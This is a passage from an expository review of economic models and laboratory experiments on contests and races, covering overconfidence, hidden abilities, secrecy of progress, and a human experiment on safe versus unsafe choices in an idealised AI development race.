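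An agreement to go slowly is harder to verify in this way. Pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* depends on each firm seeing the other's capability, which also shows them who is ahead. If the race is close, learning this could lead both to cut corners, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Neither model shows whether publishing both firms' progress would make a close race safer on balance, because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have no precautions to drop and the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model can't respond to each other's restraint.

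## Models of competitors who over- or underestimate their rivals

Competitors in the models so far may know little about their rivals, but they assign correct probabilities to what they don't know. Real competitors may hold beliefs that are wrong on average, and these errors can change effort and safety in ways that uncertainty alone does not.

### Uncertainty and error

Suppose an intelligence agency thinks a foreign power has between 50 and 150 missiles, with 100 as its best guess. The agency is uncertain but unbiased if the true number averages 100 over all the times it makes such a guess, and it overestimates its rivals if the average is 60. A single case cannot show whether the agency is biased, because an unbiased agency will also sometimes guess 100 when the true number is 60.

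Reasonable uncertainty about one's own ability can look like overplacement, the belief that one ranks higher among competitors than one does. Suppose half of all drivers are good and never have accidents, while each of the others has a 40% chance of an accident. Then 80% of drivers have no accident, and each of them can reasonably put the chance of being a good driver at 62.5%. So 80% of drivers think they are probably in the better half, yet their beliefs are right on average. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2008), in *A Proper Test of Overconfidence*, ran two experiments and in both rejected the hypothesis that no rational model could have produced the data.

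### Misjudging how hard a rival will try

In a lottery contest with a prize of 1 and a unit cost of effort, a competitor's best reply to a rival's effort of y is x = √y − y, the effort at which its marginal gain, y/(x + y)², equals its marginal cost of 1. This reply rises until y reaches 0.25, where x is also 0.25, and then falls to zero when y reaches 1. The competitor is the favourite and tries harder than its rival when y is below 0.25, and it is the underdog when y is above that.

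| Rival's true effort | Effort the competitor expects | Competitor's own effort | Chance of winning | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.640 |
| 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 86% | 0.617 |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 40% | 0.160 |
| 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 31% | 0.148 |

Overestimating a rival therefore makes a favourite try harder and an underdog try less hard. Underestimating a rival makes the favourite ease off and the underdog try harder than it should.

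These mistakes change effort a lot but profit only a little. The favourite in the table works 50% harder than it should but loses less than 4% of its profit, because the extra effort also wins it a few more contests. Competitors may therefore be slow to learn from experience that they have misjudged a rival.

These examples hold the rival's effort fixed, as it would be if the rival didn't know about the mistake. A rival that could influence the competitor's beliefs would want to look weaker than it is if it is the underdog, and stronger if it is the favourite. An organiser might also want to correct a mistake. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) describes a model by Deng and colleagues in which an employer decides whether to tell an established employee, who has biased beliefs about a new colleague's cost of effort, what that cost really is. Revealing it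 removes the bias as well as the uncertainty, so the earlier rankings of private and public information, which assume unbiased beliefs, may not hold.

### Misjudging a lead in a dangerous race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. If enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.4 ahead but believes it is only 0.2 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.4, which raises the risk of disaster from 0.6 to 0.8. The leader would have won at 0.4 too, so the extra risk doesn't improve its chance of winning.

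Overestimating the lead is dangerous too. A leader that believes it is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, which is too high to keep it in front. When enmity is 1, the model predicts that the runner-up takes no precautions, so the runner-up wins and disaster is certain. A runner-up that knew about the mistake could win with a safety level just under 0.2, but the risk of disaster would still be about 0.8.

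Overconfidence can make the race safer when information is private. With two teams, and with enmity and the highest possible capability (μ) both equal to 1, each team's safety level is half its own capability. A team with a capability of 0.6 that believes it has 0.8 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.3. If its rival is unbiased and unaware of the mistake, the team's chance of winning falls from 60% to 40%, and the risk of disaster falls from 66% to 63%. This assumes that the team overrates only its capability. A team that also overrated its precautions could be more dangerous than it realised.

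### What an overconfident competitor gets wrong

In *Overconfidence in Economic Contests*, Ando (2004) models a competitor's ability as the value it places on winning. He finds that overestimating one's own ability always makes a competitor more aggressive, but underestimating a rival's ability does not always do so.

In a lottery contest for a prize worth 1, two equal competitors with correct beliefs each exert 0.25 and make an average profit of 0.25. If both still expect 0.25 from their rival but overestimate the prize at 1.44, each exerts 0.35 and average profit falls to 0.15. If both value the prize correctly but expect only 0.16 from their rival, each exerts 0.24 and average profit rises slightly, to 0.26. These results hold even if neither competitor knows about the other's mistake. An organiser who wants more effort benefits from the first mistake and loses a little from the second.

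*Overconfidence can improve an agent's relative and absolute performance in contests* (Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst, 2011) considers a competitor that underestimates its own cost of effort and faces an unbiased rival. Suppose both have a cost of 1 per unit of effort, but one believes its own cost is 2/3, and the rival knows this. The overconfident competitor exerts effort of 0.36 and the rival responds with 0.24, so the overconfident one wins 60% of the time. Its true profit is 0.24, slightly less than the 0.25 it would make without the bias, but the rival's profit drops to 0.16. Total effort rises from 0.50 to 0.60, which benefits the organiser.

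An overconfident competitor can also gain in absolute terms if it really is the favourite. Suppose its true cost is 0.5 and its rival's is 1. With correct beliefs, it would exert an effort of 0.44 and make a profit of 0.44. If it believes its cost is only 0.25, it exerts 0.64, and a rival that knows this cuts its own effort from 0.22 to 0.16. The favourite's profit rises to 0.48, but only because the rival cuts back. If the rival did not know about the bias and still exerted 0.22, the favourite's profit would fall to 0.42.

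Santos-Pinto and Sekeris reach nearly opposite conclusions by changing what the competitor is wrong about. They argue that people usually know what a prize is worth and what effort costs them, but overestimate their chances of winning. In their model, an overconfident competitor believes that each unit of its effort counts as λ units, with λ above 1. This is mathematically the same as believing that each unit of the rival's effort counts as only 1/λ, whereas in Ando's model misjudging oneself and misjudging the rival have different effects.

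A higher λ makes each unit of effort seem more useful, but it also makes the competitor think it is already well ahead. Between two equally able competitors, the second effect is stronger. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024), in *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests*, prove that any overconfidence lowers both sides' efforts in a lottery contest. If one competitor has a λ of 3 and its unbiased rival knows this, the overconfident one exerts effort of 0.20 and the rival 0.25. The overconfident competitor wins only 45% of the time, but its profit is almost unchanged. Its rival's profit rises from 0.25 to 0.30, and the organiser gets less effort.

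*Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, in its 2024 version, shows that a weak competitor's overconfidence can lead both sides to exert more effort. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and a unit of the underdog's effort counts for a quarter of a unit of the favourite's. With correct beliefs, both exert 0.16. If the underdog thinks its effort counts for half a unit, and the favourite knows this, the underdog exerts 0.24 and the favourite 0.18. The underdog's chance of winning rises only from 20% to 24%, and its average profit falls from 0.04 to less than 0.01. The organiser gains because total effort rises from 0.32 to 0.42.

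### Overconfidence in a larger field

With n equally able and equally overconfident competitors, each exerts λ(n − 1)/(λ + n − 1)². This effort is highest when λ equals n − 1, so the effect of overconfidence depends on the size of the field:

| Competitors | Total effort, no bias | Total effort, λ = 3 | Total effort, λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
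| 10 | 0.90 | 1.88 | 2.40 |

Two overconfident competitors both put in less effort, which benefits them and hurts the organiser. In a field of five, overconfidence raises effort instead. An unbiased competitor knows that it will probably lose, but one with a λ of 3 thinks its chance of winning is 43% rather than 20%, so effort seems more worthwhile. Five such competitors together spend more than the prize is worth, and each loses 4.5% of the prize's value on average.

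Overconfidence also changes who competes. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris show that it attracts more entrants, even when it makes the contest more expensive. Unbiased competitors may then stay out. For example, the five competitors with a λ of 3 exert a total effort of 1.22, and an unbiased competitor's best reply to any total above 1 is to exert no effort.

All these calculations assume that each competitor knows its rival's bias but believes its own view of itself is correct. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris support this assumption with studies in which managers and internet businesspeople recognised overconfidence in others but not in themselves. But they also cite an experiment by Ludwig and Nafziger in which most participants thought other people were unbiased. When two competitors are equally biased, the assumption doesn't affect effort. Each would exert the same effort if it wrongly thought its rival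 agreed that it was the stronger of the two, because it would then expect the rival to be discouraged.

### Luck, early success and persistence

Overconfidence has different effects in a rank-order tournament, where luck affects performance. Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Positive Self-Image in Tournaments*, studies workers who overrate their own productivity but recognize that their rival does the same. Their employer can gain by setting prizes with these biases in mind, while the workers lose because their overconfidence leads them to make poor choices.

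Competitors may also choose how much luck affects the result. *Less Risk, More Effort* (Jacober and Santos-Pinto, 2025) models two competitors that know about each other's biases. They first choose a safe or a risky method, then decide how hard to work. Equally able, unbiased competitors both choose the risky method because it makes effort matter less, so both can work less. A competitor that believes it is far ahead prefers the safe method, since bad luck could make it lose. Effort matters more with the safe method, so overconfident competitors may work harder than unbiased ones, which benefits the organiser. However, slightly overconfident competitors still choose the risky method, and extremely overconfident ones ease off. Risk here means variation in performance rather than danger to others, so the model does not show that overconfident competitors would take fewer safety shortcuts.

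In *Learning and Overconfidence in Elimination Contests*, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025) find that a first-round win increases a newcomer's overconfidence if few newcomers are able, and reduces it otherwise. For example, suppose able newcomers are twice as likely as others to win the first round. If 10% of newcomers are able but one believes it has a 20% chance of being able, a win raises its estimate to 33%, when the correct figure is 18%. Its error grows from 10 to 15 percentage points. If 70% are able and the newcomer puts its chance at 80%, a win shrinks the error from 10 points to less than 7.

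Overconfidence can also keep competitors searching for longer. *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)* (Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2026) models innovators whose projects rise and fall in value at random, and who can always use the best version found so far. Each innovator wrongly believes that its own project tends to improve. It knows that the others believe the same about theirs, but thinks they are mistaken.

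Innovators in the model also care about their rank, but this example leaves rank out to show how the bias works. Suppose searching costs 1 per unit of time and the change in the project's value over that time has a variance of 1. An unbiased innovator quits when its project falls 0.5 below its best version. An overconfident innovator that expects the project to improve by 0.5 per unit of time waits until it has fallen 0.69 below. This raises the average value of its best discovery from 0.50 to 0.69, but the longer search cuts its average profit from 0.25 to 0.21. Other people may benefit from the better discoveries even though the innovators lose. Howes and colleagues find that overconfidence also makes success more unequal, because persistence most helps those who were already doing well.

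### How overconfidence could evolve

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) shows why overconfidence could survive experience and natural selection even if it often costs people money. In the model, two individuals each decide whether to claim a resource worth r, and each claims it if it thinks it is the stronger. A lone claimant gets the resource without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger gets the resource.

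Johnson and Fowler model uncertainty and bias separately. Each individual overestimates or underestimates its rival's capability by an amount ε, with equal probability, so its errors about rivals cancel out on average. It may also overestimate its own capability by a fixed amount k. Rivals cannot see k, so overconfidence does not help an individual by deterring them.

An unbiased individual sometimes overestimates a slightly weaker rival and gives up a resource it would have won. An individual whose bias k equals ε never does this, because the bias cancels out its largest overestimate of the rival, but it sometimes fights a rival stronger by as much as 2ε. Johnson and Fowler find that when r is more than 1.5 times c, the only stable population is one in which everyone has this bias. When r is less than a third of c, underconfidence can become dominant instead. If errors about rivals follow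 a bell curve, overconfidence prevails once r is more than about 0.7 times c.

A bias that helps each individual can still hurt the population. Suppose the resource is worth 1.8 units, a fight does 1 unit of damage to each side, and two rivals' capabilities differ by less than ε. If both are unbiased, each claims the resource half the time, and their combined gain averages 0.85. If both have a bias of ε, the stronger always claims it and the weaker does so half the time. The resource never goes unclaimed, but they fight twice as often, and their combined gain falls to 0.80. The bias hurts rivals whose capabilities differ by between ε and 2ε even more, because without it they would never fight.

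The bias that evolves is larger when individuals are more uncertain about their rivals. Johnson and Fowler therefore expect overconfidence to be especially common in international relations and with new technologies, provided the prize is large enough compared with the losses from competing. They acknowledge that a bias that helped people in humanity's past may be harmful in modern war, where the losses from fighting can be much larger relative to the prize.

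## Laboratory contests with hidden or misjudged rivals

In a laboratory contest, the experimenter controls each subject's ability, which is represented by a value for the prize or a cost of effort. A computer assigns this number and shows it either to that subject alone or to everyone. Effort is usually money that subjects spend from a budget, and they keep what is left plus any prizes. Because the experimenter knows every ability and tells the subjects how the computer draws them, the experimenter can use theory to calculate the exact equilibrium and compare it with what subjects spend.

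### All-pay auctions with private abilities

Noussair and Silver (2006), in *Behavior in all-pay auctions with incomplete information*, ran all-pay auctions among six bidders who each knew only their own value for the prize. If values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, six bidders in equilibrium together spend 0.71 on average, the same as in an ordinary sealed-bid auction where only the winner pays. The subjects spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount, and more than bidders in a similar experiment with ordinary auctions. Their bids moved closer to equilibrium with experience, so some of the excess was probably due to inexperience.

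Müller and Schotter (2010), in *Workaholics and Dropouts in Organizations*, tested contests among four people who each knew only their own cost of effort. The theory predicts that effort rises smoothly with ability, and the overall results fitted it. But individual subjects with low ability made little or no effort, while those with high ability tried harder than predicted. If this pattern is general, hiding abilities does less to keep weak competitors in a contest than the theory suggests.

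Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, doubt that the jump in bidding Müller and Schotter describe is general. For each of their subjects, they fitted a bidding rule that could jump at some level of cost. In their all-pay auctions, slightly more than half of the subjects jumped in the direction Müller and Schotter describe, but almost as many jumped the other way, and the average jump was not significantly different from zero. This is a weak test because it rests on three sessions of two-person contests, and a weak competitor has more reason to give up against three rivals than against one.

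Other experiments find extreme bids too. In *Bimodal bidding in experimental all-pay auctions*, Ernst and Thoni (2013) had two or three bidders compete for a prize with the same known value. In equilibrium they should randomise, with middling bids as common as high or low ones, but most bids were very high or very low. Ernst and Thoni explain this with prospect theory, in which each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. Someone who is going to lose money anyway may then prefer to bid either almost nothing or enough to have a good chance of winning. These bidders had no private abilities, so uncertainty about a rival's strength can't be the only reason for extreme bids.

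*Valuation Structure in Incomplete Information Contests* compares prizes that each competitor values differently, prizes worth the same to everyone, and a mixture of the two. Subjects spent more than the equilibrium amount on average in all three cases. When the prize had a common value that nobody knew exactly, they often bid more than it was worth on average to someone who won with that bid. In theory, a competitor with favorable private information, such as a mining company with a good survey result, profits from its rival's ignorance, but many subjects bid so much that they could expect a loss.

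### Whether information changes spending in lottery contests

Subjects usually overspend in lottery contests even when they know that all competitors are equally able. *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games* (Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton, 2013) lists 23 versions of such contests from earlier experiments. Average spending was above the equilibrium level in 20 of them, and the median was 61% above it.

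Risk aversion is unlikely to cause the overspending, because more risk-averse subjects tend to spend less. Fallucchi and colleagues mention two better candidates, mistakes and the pleasure of winning. The amount of overspending also depends partly on the budget the experimenter provides. In two experiments by Sheremeta, four people competed for a prize of 120 points, and each should have spent 22.5 whether the budget was 120, 60 or 40. Those with 120 points spent 52% too much, those with 60 spent 33% too much, and those with 40 spent 4% too little, although only 12 people had the smallest budget.

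Brookins and Ryvkin directly tested the effect of hiding abilities, in contests that Fallucchi and colleagues cite as another case of heavy overspending. Groups of two or four competed under three conditions. In the first, everyone had the same cost of effort and knew it. In the second, costs differed and everyone knew all of them. In the third, costs differed and each person knew only their own. With two competitors, theory predicts that a person tries harder against a rival known to have the same cost than against one whose cost is unknown, but Brookins and Ryvkin did not detect this difference at any level of cost. In groups of four, people with high costs did spend more when they knew that everyone else's costs were just as high.

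The missing effect in pairs is unsurprising. In the earlier example with costs of 1 or 3, the predicted difference for a low-cost competitor was only 14%. Variation between subjects can easily hide a difference of that size when many of them overspend by half or more. The result fits the theoretical finding that revealing abilities changes little in a two-person lottery contest, but it can't show the direction of the small effect.

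Revealing the number of rivals can affect investment more than theory predicts. *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2019) reports an experiment in which subjects chose between entering a contest and taking a fixed payment. Some entrants then learned how many others had entered. In equilibrium, this disclosure should not change average total investment. It had no effect when the fixed payment was small, but it raised investment when the payment was large and few people entered. Entrants who knew they were in a small contest overspent heavily, while those who only suspected it spent less.

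### When rivals' spending stays hidden

Competitors who meet repeatedly may know each other's abilities but not each other's effort. Fallucchi and colleagues put 123 students at the University of Nottingham into groups of three for 60 rounds. In each round, everyone received 1,000 points and could spend any of them competing for a prize of 1,000 points. In equilibrium, each student would spend about 222 points, for a group total of about 667.

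Half the groups played a lottery contest, and the other half divided the prize in proportion to spending, which gives the same average winnings without the luck. In some groups, subjects saw everybody's spending and earnings after each round, while in others they saw only their own. In a follow-up experiment with a lottery contest, subjects chose whether to spend publicly or privately.

| Contest | What subjects saw after each round | Group spending, rounds 31–60 | Compared with equilibrium |
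|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prize | own results | 657 | −2% |
| Shared prize | everyone's spending and earnings | 794 | +19% |
| Lottery | own results | 1,110 | +66% |
| Lottery | everyone's spending and earnings | 752 | +13% |
| Lottery | own results and rivals' public spending | 1,196 | +79% |

Secrecy lowered spending when the groups shared the prize but raised it in the lottery. A subject who receives a quarter of a shared prize after spending 200 can work out that the group spent 800, even without seeing the others' choices. In the lottery, subjects learn very little about the others' spending from winning or losing. Subjects who could see or infer their rivals' spending tended to move towards the best reply to it, which brought down the high spending of the early rounds, while those who could not kept overspending. In 59% of the lotteries with secret spending, the group spent more than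 the prize was worth, and in the last 30 rounds 70% of the subjects earned less than they would have by spending nothing.

Seeing rivals' spending and results also lets people copy whoever did best, which pushes spending up. Suppose three competitors in a lottery spend 100, 200 and 600, an average of 300. Their chances of winning are 1/9, 2/9 and 6/9, so the winner spends about 456 on average. If everyone then copies the winner, spending rises by about half on average, even though the biggest spender may have won by luck. Fallucchi and colleagues found signs of such copying, but subjects responded more strongly to what their rivals had spent.

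Subjects nevertheless chose secrecy when they could. In the follow-up experiment, 88% of spending in the last 30 rounds was private. More openness would probably have saved the groups money, but a subject who spent publicly gave the others information without getting any in return.

These results appeared only after many rounds. In the first 20 rounds, the difference between open and secret lotteries was not statistically significant, and an earlier 20-round experiment by Mago and colleagues found no significant difference either. Openness also works here by helping people correct a mistake. If competitors were already choosing the best reply to their rivals, showing them last round's spending should change nothing.

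### Waiting for a rival to quit

Overspending does not occur in every kind of contest. Hörisch and Kirchkamp ran wars of attrition and all-pay auctions with 282 people at the University of Mannheim. Pairs competed for a prize of 100 points in each of 24 rounds (18 in two sessions). Each subject knew their own cost of waiting but learned their rival's only after the round.

In the main version, costs were equally likely to lie anywhere between 2.2 and 4.4 points per second. A subject with a cost in the middle of this range should be willing to wait 18.4 seconds in the war of attrition, at a cost of 61 points. In the all-pay auction, where the winner also pays the full bid, the same subject should bid 13.1 seconds. Average total spending should be the same in both contests.

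Subjects who watched the seconds pass gave up too soon. Their planned waits were about 18% shorter than in equilibrium, and total spending was 21% lower. When subjects instead wrote down in advance how long they would wait, the waits were only 8% too short, which could be due to chance. Bids in the all-pay auction were 13% too high, which could also be due to chance. Writing down a waiting time and choosing one on the spot should give the same result, because a rational competitor's plan already allows for the rival's persistence. Hörisch and Kirchkamp do not know why watching made people quit earlier, but they suggest that subjects may have drawn the wrong conclusions from seeing that their rival was still there.

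Two people who meet repeatedly might learn to take turns, which would also shorten wars of attrition. Hörisch and Kirchkamp tested this by giving some subjects a new partner every round, but those subjects quit just as early. Risk aversion is a possible cause, since in their model it shortens wars of attrition more than it reduces spending in all-pay auctions.

In *War of Attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) found that subjects' waiting times were much closer to equilibrium. Nearly 200 subjects played 3,800 wars of attrition based on Fudenberg and Tirole's model of two firms in a market too small for both. Each firm earned 100 points a second while both stayed and 400 a second once it was alone, and paid a running cost that its rival could not see. Subjects saw immediately when their rival left.

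In the second half of each session, the higher-cost firm left first in 76% of cases and the lower-cost firm in 18%. In the remaining cases, time ran out. When costs were far apart, the higher-cost firm almost always left first. The median gap between actual and predicted exit times was zero. Subjects behaved the same whether staying meant losing points or forgoing points they could have earned outside the market, so loss aversion did not drive them out early.

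Oprea and colleagues also varied the chance of meeting a rival that would never quit. A firm with a cost below 100 has no reason to quit, because it makes a profit even while it shares the market. Fewer than 2% of firms were in this position when costs ranged from 95 to 405, compared with 14% when costs ranged from 40 to 460. Fights were shorter with the wider range, as theory predicts, which is direct evidence that ordinary competitors give up sooner when more of their possible rivals would never quit.

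The two experiments might have had different results because only the market experiment included a few stubborn rivals, whose presence rules out most of the equilibria that were possible in Mannheim. But that can't be the whole explanation, since anonymous subjects in Mannheim had nothing on which to base a convention about who should give way. Neither experiment reveals much about the strongest competitors, because their rivals usually quit first. In both, people with higher costs tended to quit earlier, so the more able side still tends to win even when people quit at the wrong time.

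### Races in which subjects can see the gap

Patent-race experiments involve progress as well as ability. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model, in which luck affects how fast each side advances. Two subjects invested to move towards a finishing line, and each could see the other's progress. Zizzo found only mixed support for the predictions that the leader invests more than the follower and that both invest more when the race is close.

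Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races without a finish line, in which competitors go on innovating and can win many prizes. Rivals could again see each other's positions. In theory, small changes in the parameters determine whether the rivals keep competing or one settles into a permanent lead, but subjects responded to these changes much less than predicted. In most versions, one side became an entrenched leader, and investment was highest when the rivals were close.

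Both experiments therefore test how people respond to a known gap, and can't show what happens when progress is secret. The two-breakthrough race described earlier would be a suitable test, because secrecy can shorten that race by keeping firms that are behind from quitting. But subjects who overspend might refuse to quit even when they can see that they are behind, and hiding progress would then have less effect.

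How people react to falling behind also depends on the prizes. Klein and Schmutzler (2021), in *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, compared two-stage contests that award a small prize after each stage with contests that award one large prize for performance over both. With a prize at each stage, subjects who had lost the first stage tried harder in the second than winners who had made the same effort in the first, which Klein and Schmutzler call a revenge effect. With a single large prize, falling behind intimidated subjects. When each stage has its own prize, the loser of the first starts the second level with the winner, but a laggard competing for a single prize still has to close the gap. News of a rival's lead should therefore discourage people more when there is only one prize.

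### Who thinks they would win

In the experiments described so far, the experimenter told subjects the odds of meeting each kind of rival. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999), subjects had to judge their own rank instead. Subjects in groups of 12 to 16 decided at the same time whether to enter a market. When the market had room for four firms, for example, the four best-ranked entrants earned $20, $15, $10 and $5, and every other entrant lost $10, so the gains and losses cancelled out if nine entered.

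Chance decided the ranking in some rounds, while subjects' scores on a quiz or a set of puzzles at the end of the session decided it in others. More people entered when skill decided the ranking, and entrants earned less. Since the same subjects faced the same payments in both kinds of round, a taste for gambling can't explain the difference. Subjects also predicted how many people would enter, and many entered even though they expected the average entrant to lose money, because they thought they would do better than their rivals.

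The effect was larger in groups whose members had volunteered after hearing that skill at sports or current-affairs trivia would matter. These subjects knew they were good at the quiz but gave too little weight to the fact that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo call this reference group neglect. The losses are stronger evidence of bias than a survey in which most people rate themselves above average, because Benoît and colleagues showed that such ratings can be reasonable.

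People do not always expect to win, however. Moore and Cain (2007), in *Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used a similar entry game with easy and difficult quizzes. Subjects were more willing to compete when the quiz was easy than when it was hard, although everyone in a contest faced the same questions. An easy quiz raises rivals' scores too, so it should not make anyone more likely to win.

Moore and Cain's explanation is that people know more about themselves than about others. Suppose students expect a typical score of 5 out of 10 before they see a quiz. It turns out to be easy, and they all score 9. Each is fairly sure of having done well but allows for a few mistakes, and so guesses 8. That is 3 points better than expected, and if a student puts half of the difference down to the quiz and half down to her own knowledge, she will guess that the others scored 6.5. The same reasoning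 works in reverse for a hard quiz on which everyone scores 1:

| Quiz | Everyone's true score | Guess about own score | Guess about others' scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 8 | 6.5 | underestimates own score, but thinks she is above average |
| Hard | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | overestimates own score, but thinks she is below average |

Underplacement, the opposite of overplacement, is thinking that one ranks lower than one does. In this example, both errors come from sensible guesses based on limited information. They would cancel out over a mixture of easy and hard quizzes, but in any one quiz everybody makes the same mistake.

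Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, found the pattern in the table when 82 students took 18 short trivia quizzes and guessed their own and others' scores. On hard quizzes, students overestimated their scores but thought they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores but thought they had done better than others. A student could therefore be overconfident about a hard task yet pessimistic about the competition. Moore and Healy also describe a third kind of overconfidence, being too sure that one's estimate is accurate, and found it more persistent than overestimating one's score or one's standing relative to others.

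Overplacement seems to be more common outside such quizzes. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis of 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants, found that people on average rated themselves well above their typical peer. The effect was larger for personality traits than for abilities, and few of the samples came from contests with money at stake, so the meta-analysis doesn't show how often competitors misjudge a rival in a race.

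### Whether a frontier race is an easy or a hard quiz

Building a technology that nobody has built before seems similar to taking a hard quiz. A team that has struggled for two years knows all of its own failures but sees few of its rivals', so it may conclude that it is behind when everyone is stuck. If two teams are level, each may then think it is behind. In a lottery contest, this belief would make both reduce their effort, but in a dangerous race it could make both take risks to catch up.

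But the people in such a race resemble Camerer and Lovallo's volunteers. They joined because they believed they were good at the work, and investors chose them because they believed so too. Each team may underestimate how carefully its rivals' staff were chosen.

In Moore and Cain's explanation, difficulty is also relative to what people expected. If a new method works better than anyone had hoped, a laboratory sees its own success immediately and may give its own skill too much credit, although rivals using similar methods are doing just as well in private. Overplacement should therefore be common after an unexpected run of progress, and underplacement after an unexpected obstacle. These errors would shrink if the laboratories published their results promptly. The predictions are extrapolated from trivia quizzes, and a laboratory with good intelligence about its rivals would have to guess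 less from its own experience.

### What small prizes and student subjects leave open

The prizes in these contests are small. A prize of 1,000 points was worth 15 pence in Nottingham, and a prize in Mannheim was worth half a euro. In Nottingham, the favourite in the earlier example would have lost about a third of a penny by working 50% harder than it should. Subjects may reasonably value the pleasure of winning more than that, but a company spending billions has more reason to work out carefully how much effort to make.

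*Contests with money and time* tests whether people compete differently when they bid time instead of money. Subjects had to sit in the laboratory doing nothing, and bid extra waiting time for the chance to leave early. Losers had to stay for the time they had bid. Subjects behaved much as they did in an equivalent all-pay auction for money, so the results do not seem to depend on subjects treating the experimenter's cash as free, though an hour of boredom is still a small loss compared with bankruptcy or war.

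Students differ from executives and generals in experience as well as stakes. Professionals may have learned to avoid some of these mistakes, but people who reach the top of competitive organisations may also enjoy winning more than most. The subjects also choose alone, while governments and companies decide through committees and advisers, who may correct or reinforce an individual's error.

Another difference is that students can learn by playing the same contest dozens of times, while a race to a new technology may happen only once. In Nottingham, overspending fell from 37% in the first 30 rounds to 13% in the last 30 among groups that saw everyone's spending. The early rounds are therefore a better guide to such a race than the later ones, when behaviour had moved closer to equilibrium.

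## Experiments in which people and language models trade safety for speed

In the laboratory contests described so far, subjects could overspend or quit too early, but they could not trade safety for speed. Two studies from 2026 let players choose between a slow, safe way of advancing and a fast, risky one. Players could always see how far their rival had got, as in the older patent-race experiments. The studies therefore show how players respond to a known lead or lag, and can only suggest how they would respond if progress were secret.

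### A race with two speeds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them. Each person played a company in a technology race. In every round, both companies chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tied shared the prize.

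In each round, each company also earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe company earned 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. A company therefore earned more in any single round by choosing Unsafe, whatever its rival chose.

At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose all its points, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner that chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 20% chance of losing everything. Companies that tied faced the same risk, but a company that lost the race faced none, however often it had chosen Unsafe.

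Two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each on average, but one Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival that always chooses Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice raises a player's expected earnings to 99 points, with only a 10% chance of a setback.

A player can also score higher by staying slightly behind. If the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Unsafe, a player who also always chooses Unsafe earns 6.8 points on average. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on earns 16.6, because they stay half a step behind and never risk a setback. In most of the dangerous races modelled earlier, by contrast, a disaster also hurts the loser.

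### What people chose

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before the experiment, and the data supported neither. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict how they would play. The group with a maximum risk of 10%, which they added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, so even a ninefold increase in the maximum risk made only a modest difference.

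The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the most detailed regression, this effect has a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002) for a player whose own last choice was Safe. Such a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it 65% of the time after seeing the rival do so.

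The study's title refers to a second pattern, which is less secure. In the same regression, being a step ahead reduces Unsafe play, with a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048), but this figure applies only when both players have just chosen Safe. The effect of position depends on the player's own last choice, and after an Unsafe choice it changes direction (the interaction has a coefficient of 0.466, p = 0.011). Adding up the coefficients gives the following chances of choosing Unsafe, for a player who would do so half the time if the race were level:

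| Choices in the last round | Player one step behind | Player one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 57% | 43% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 52% | 48% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 46% | 54% |
| Both Unsafe | 45% | 55% |

Falling behind thus goes with more risk-taking among players who have just chosen Safe and less among those who have just chosen Unsafe. One possible reason is that Unsafe choices put players ahead, so a lead partly reflects a player's liking for risk. The regression controls for this only by including each player's first choice. Without that choice, the coefficient for position after two Safe choices shrinks to −0.238 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.113).

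The registered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race, also casts some doubt on both patterns. In it, neither the rival's last choice (p = 0.057) nor position (p = 0.064) is quite significant at the usual 5% level. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the regressions show associations rather than causes. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would better test whether falling behind makes people reckless.

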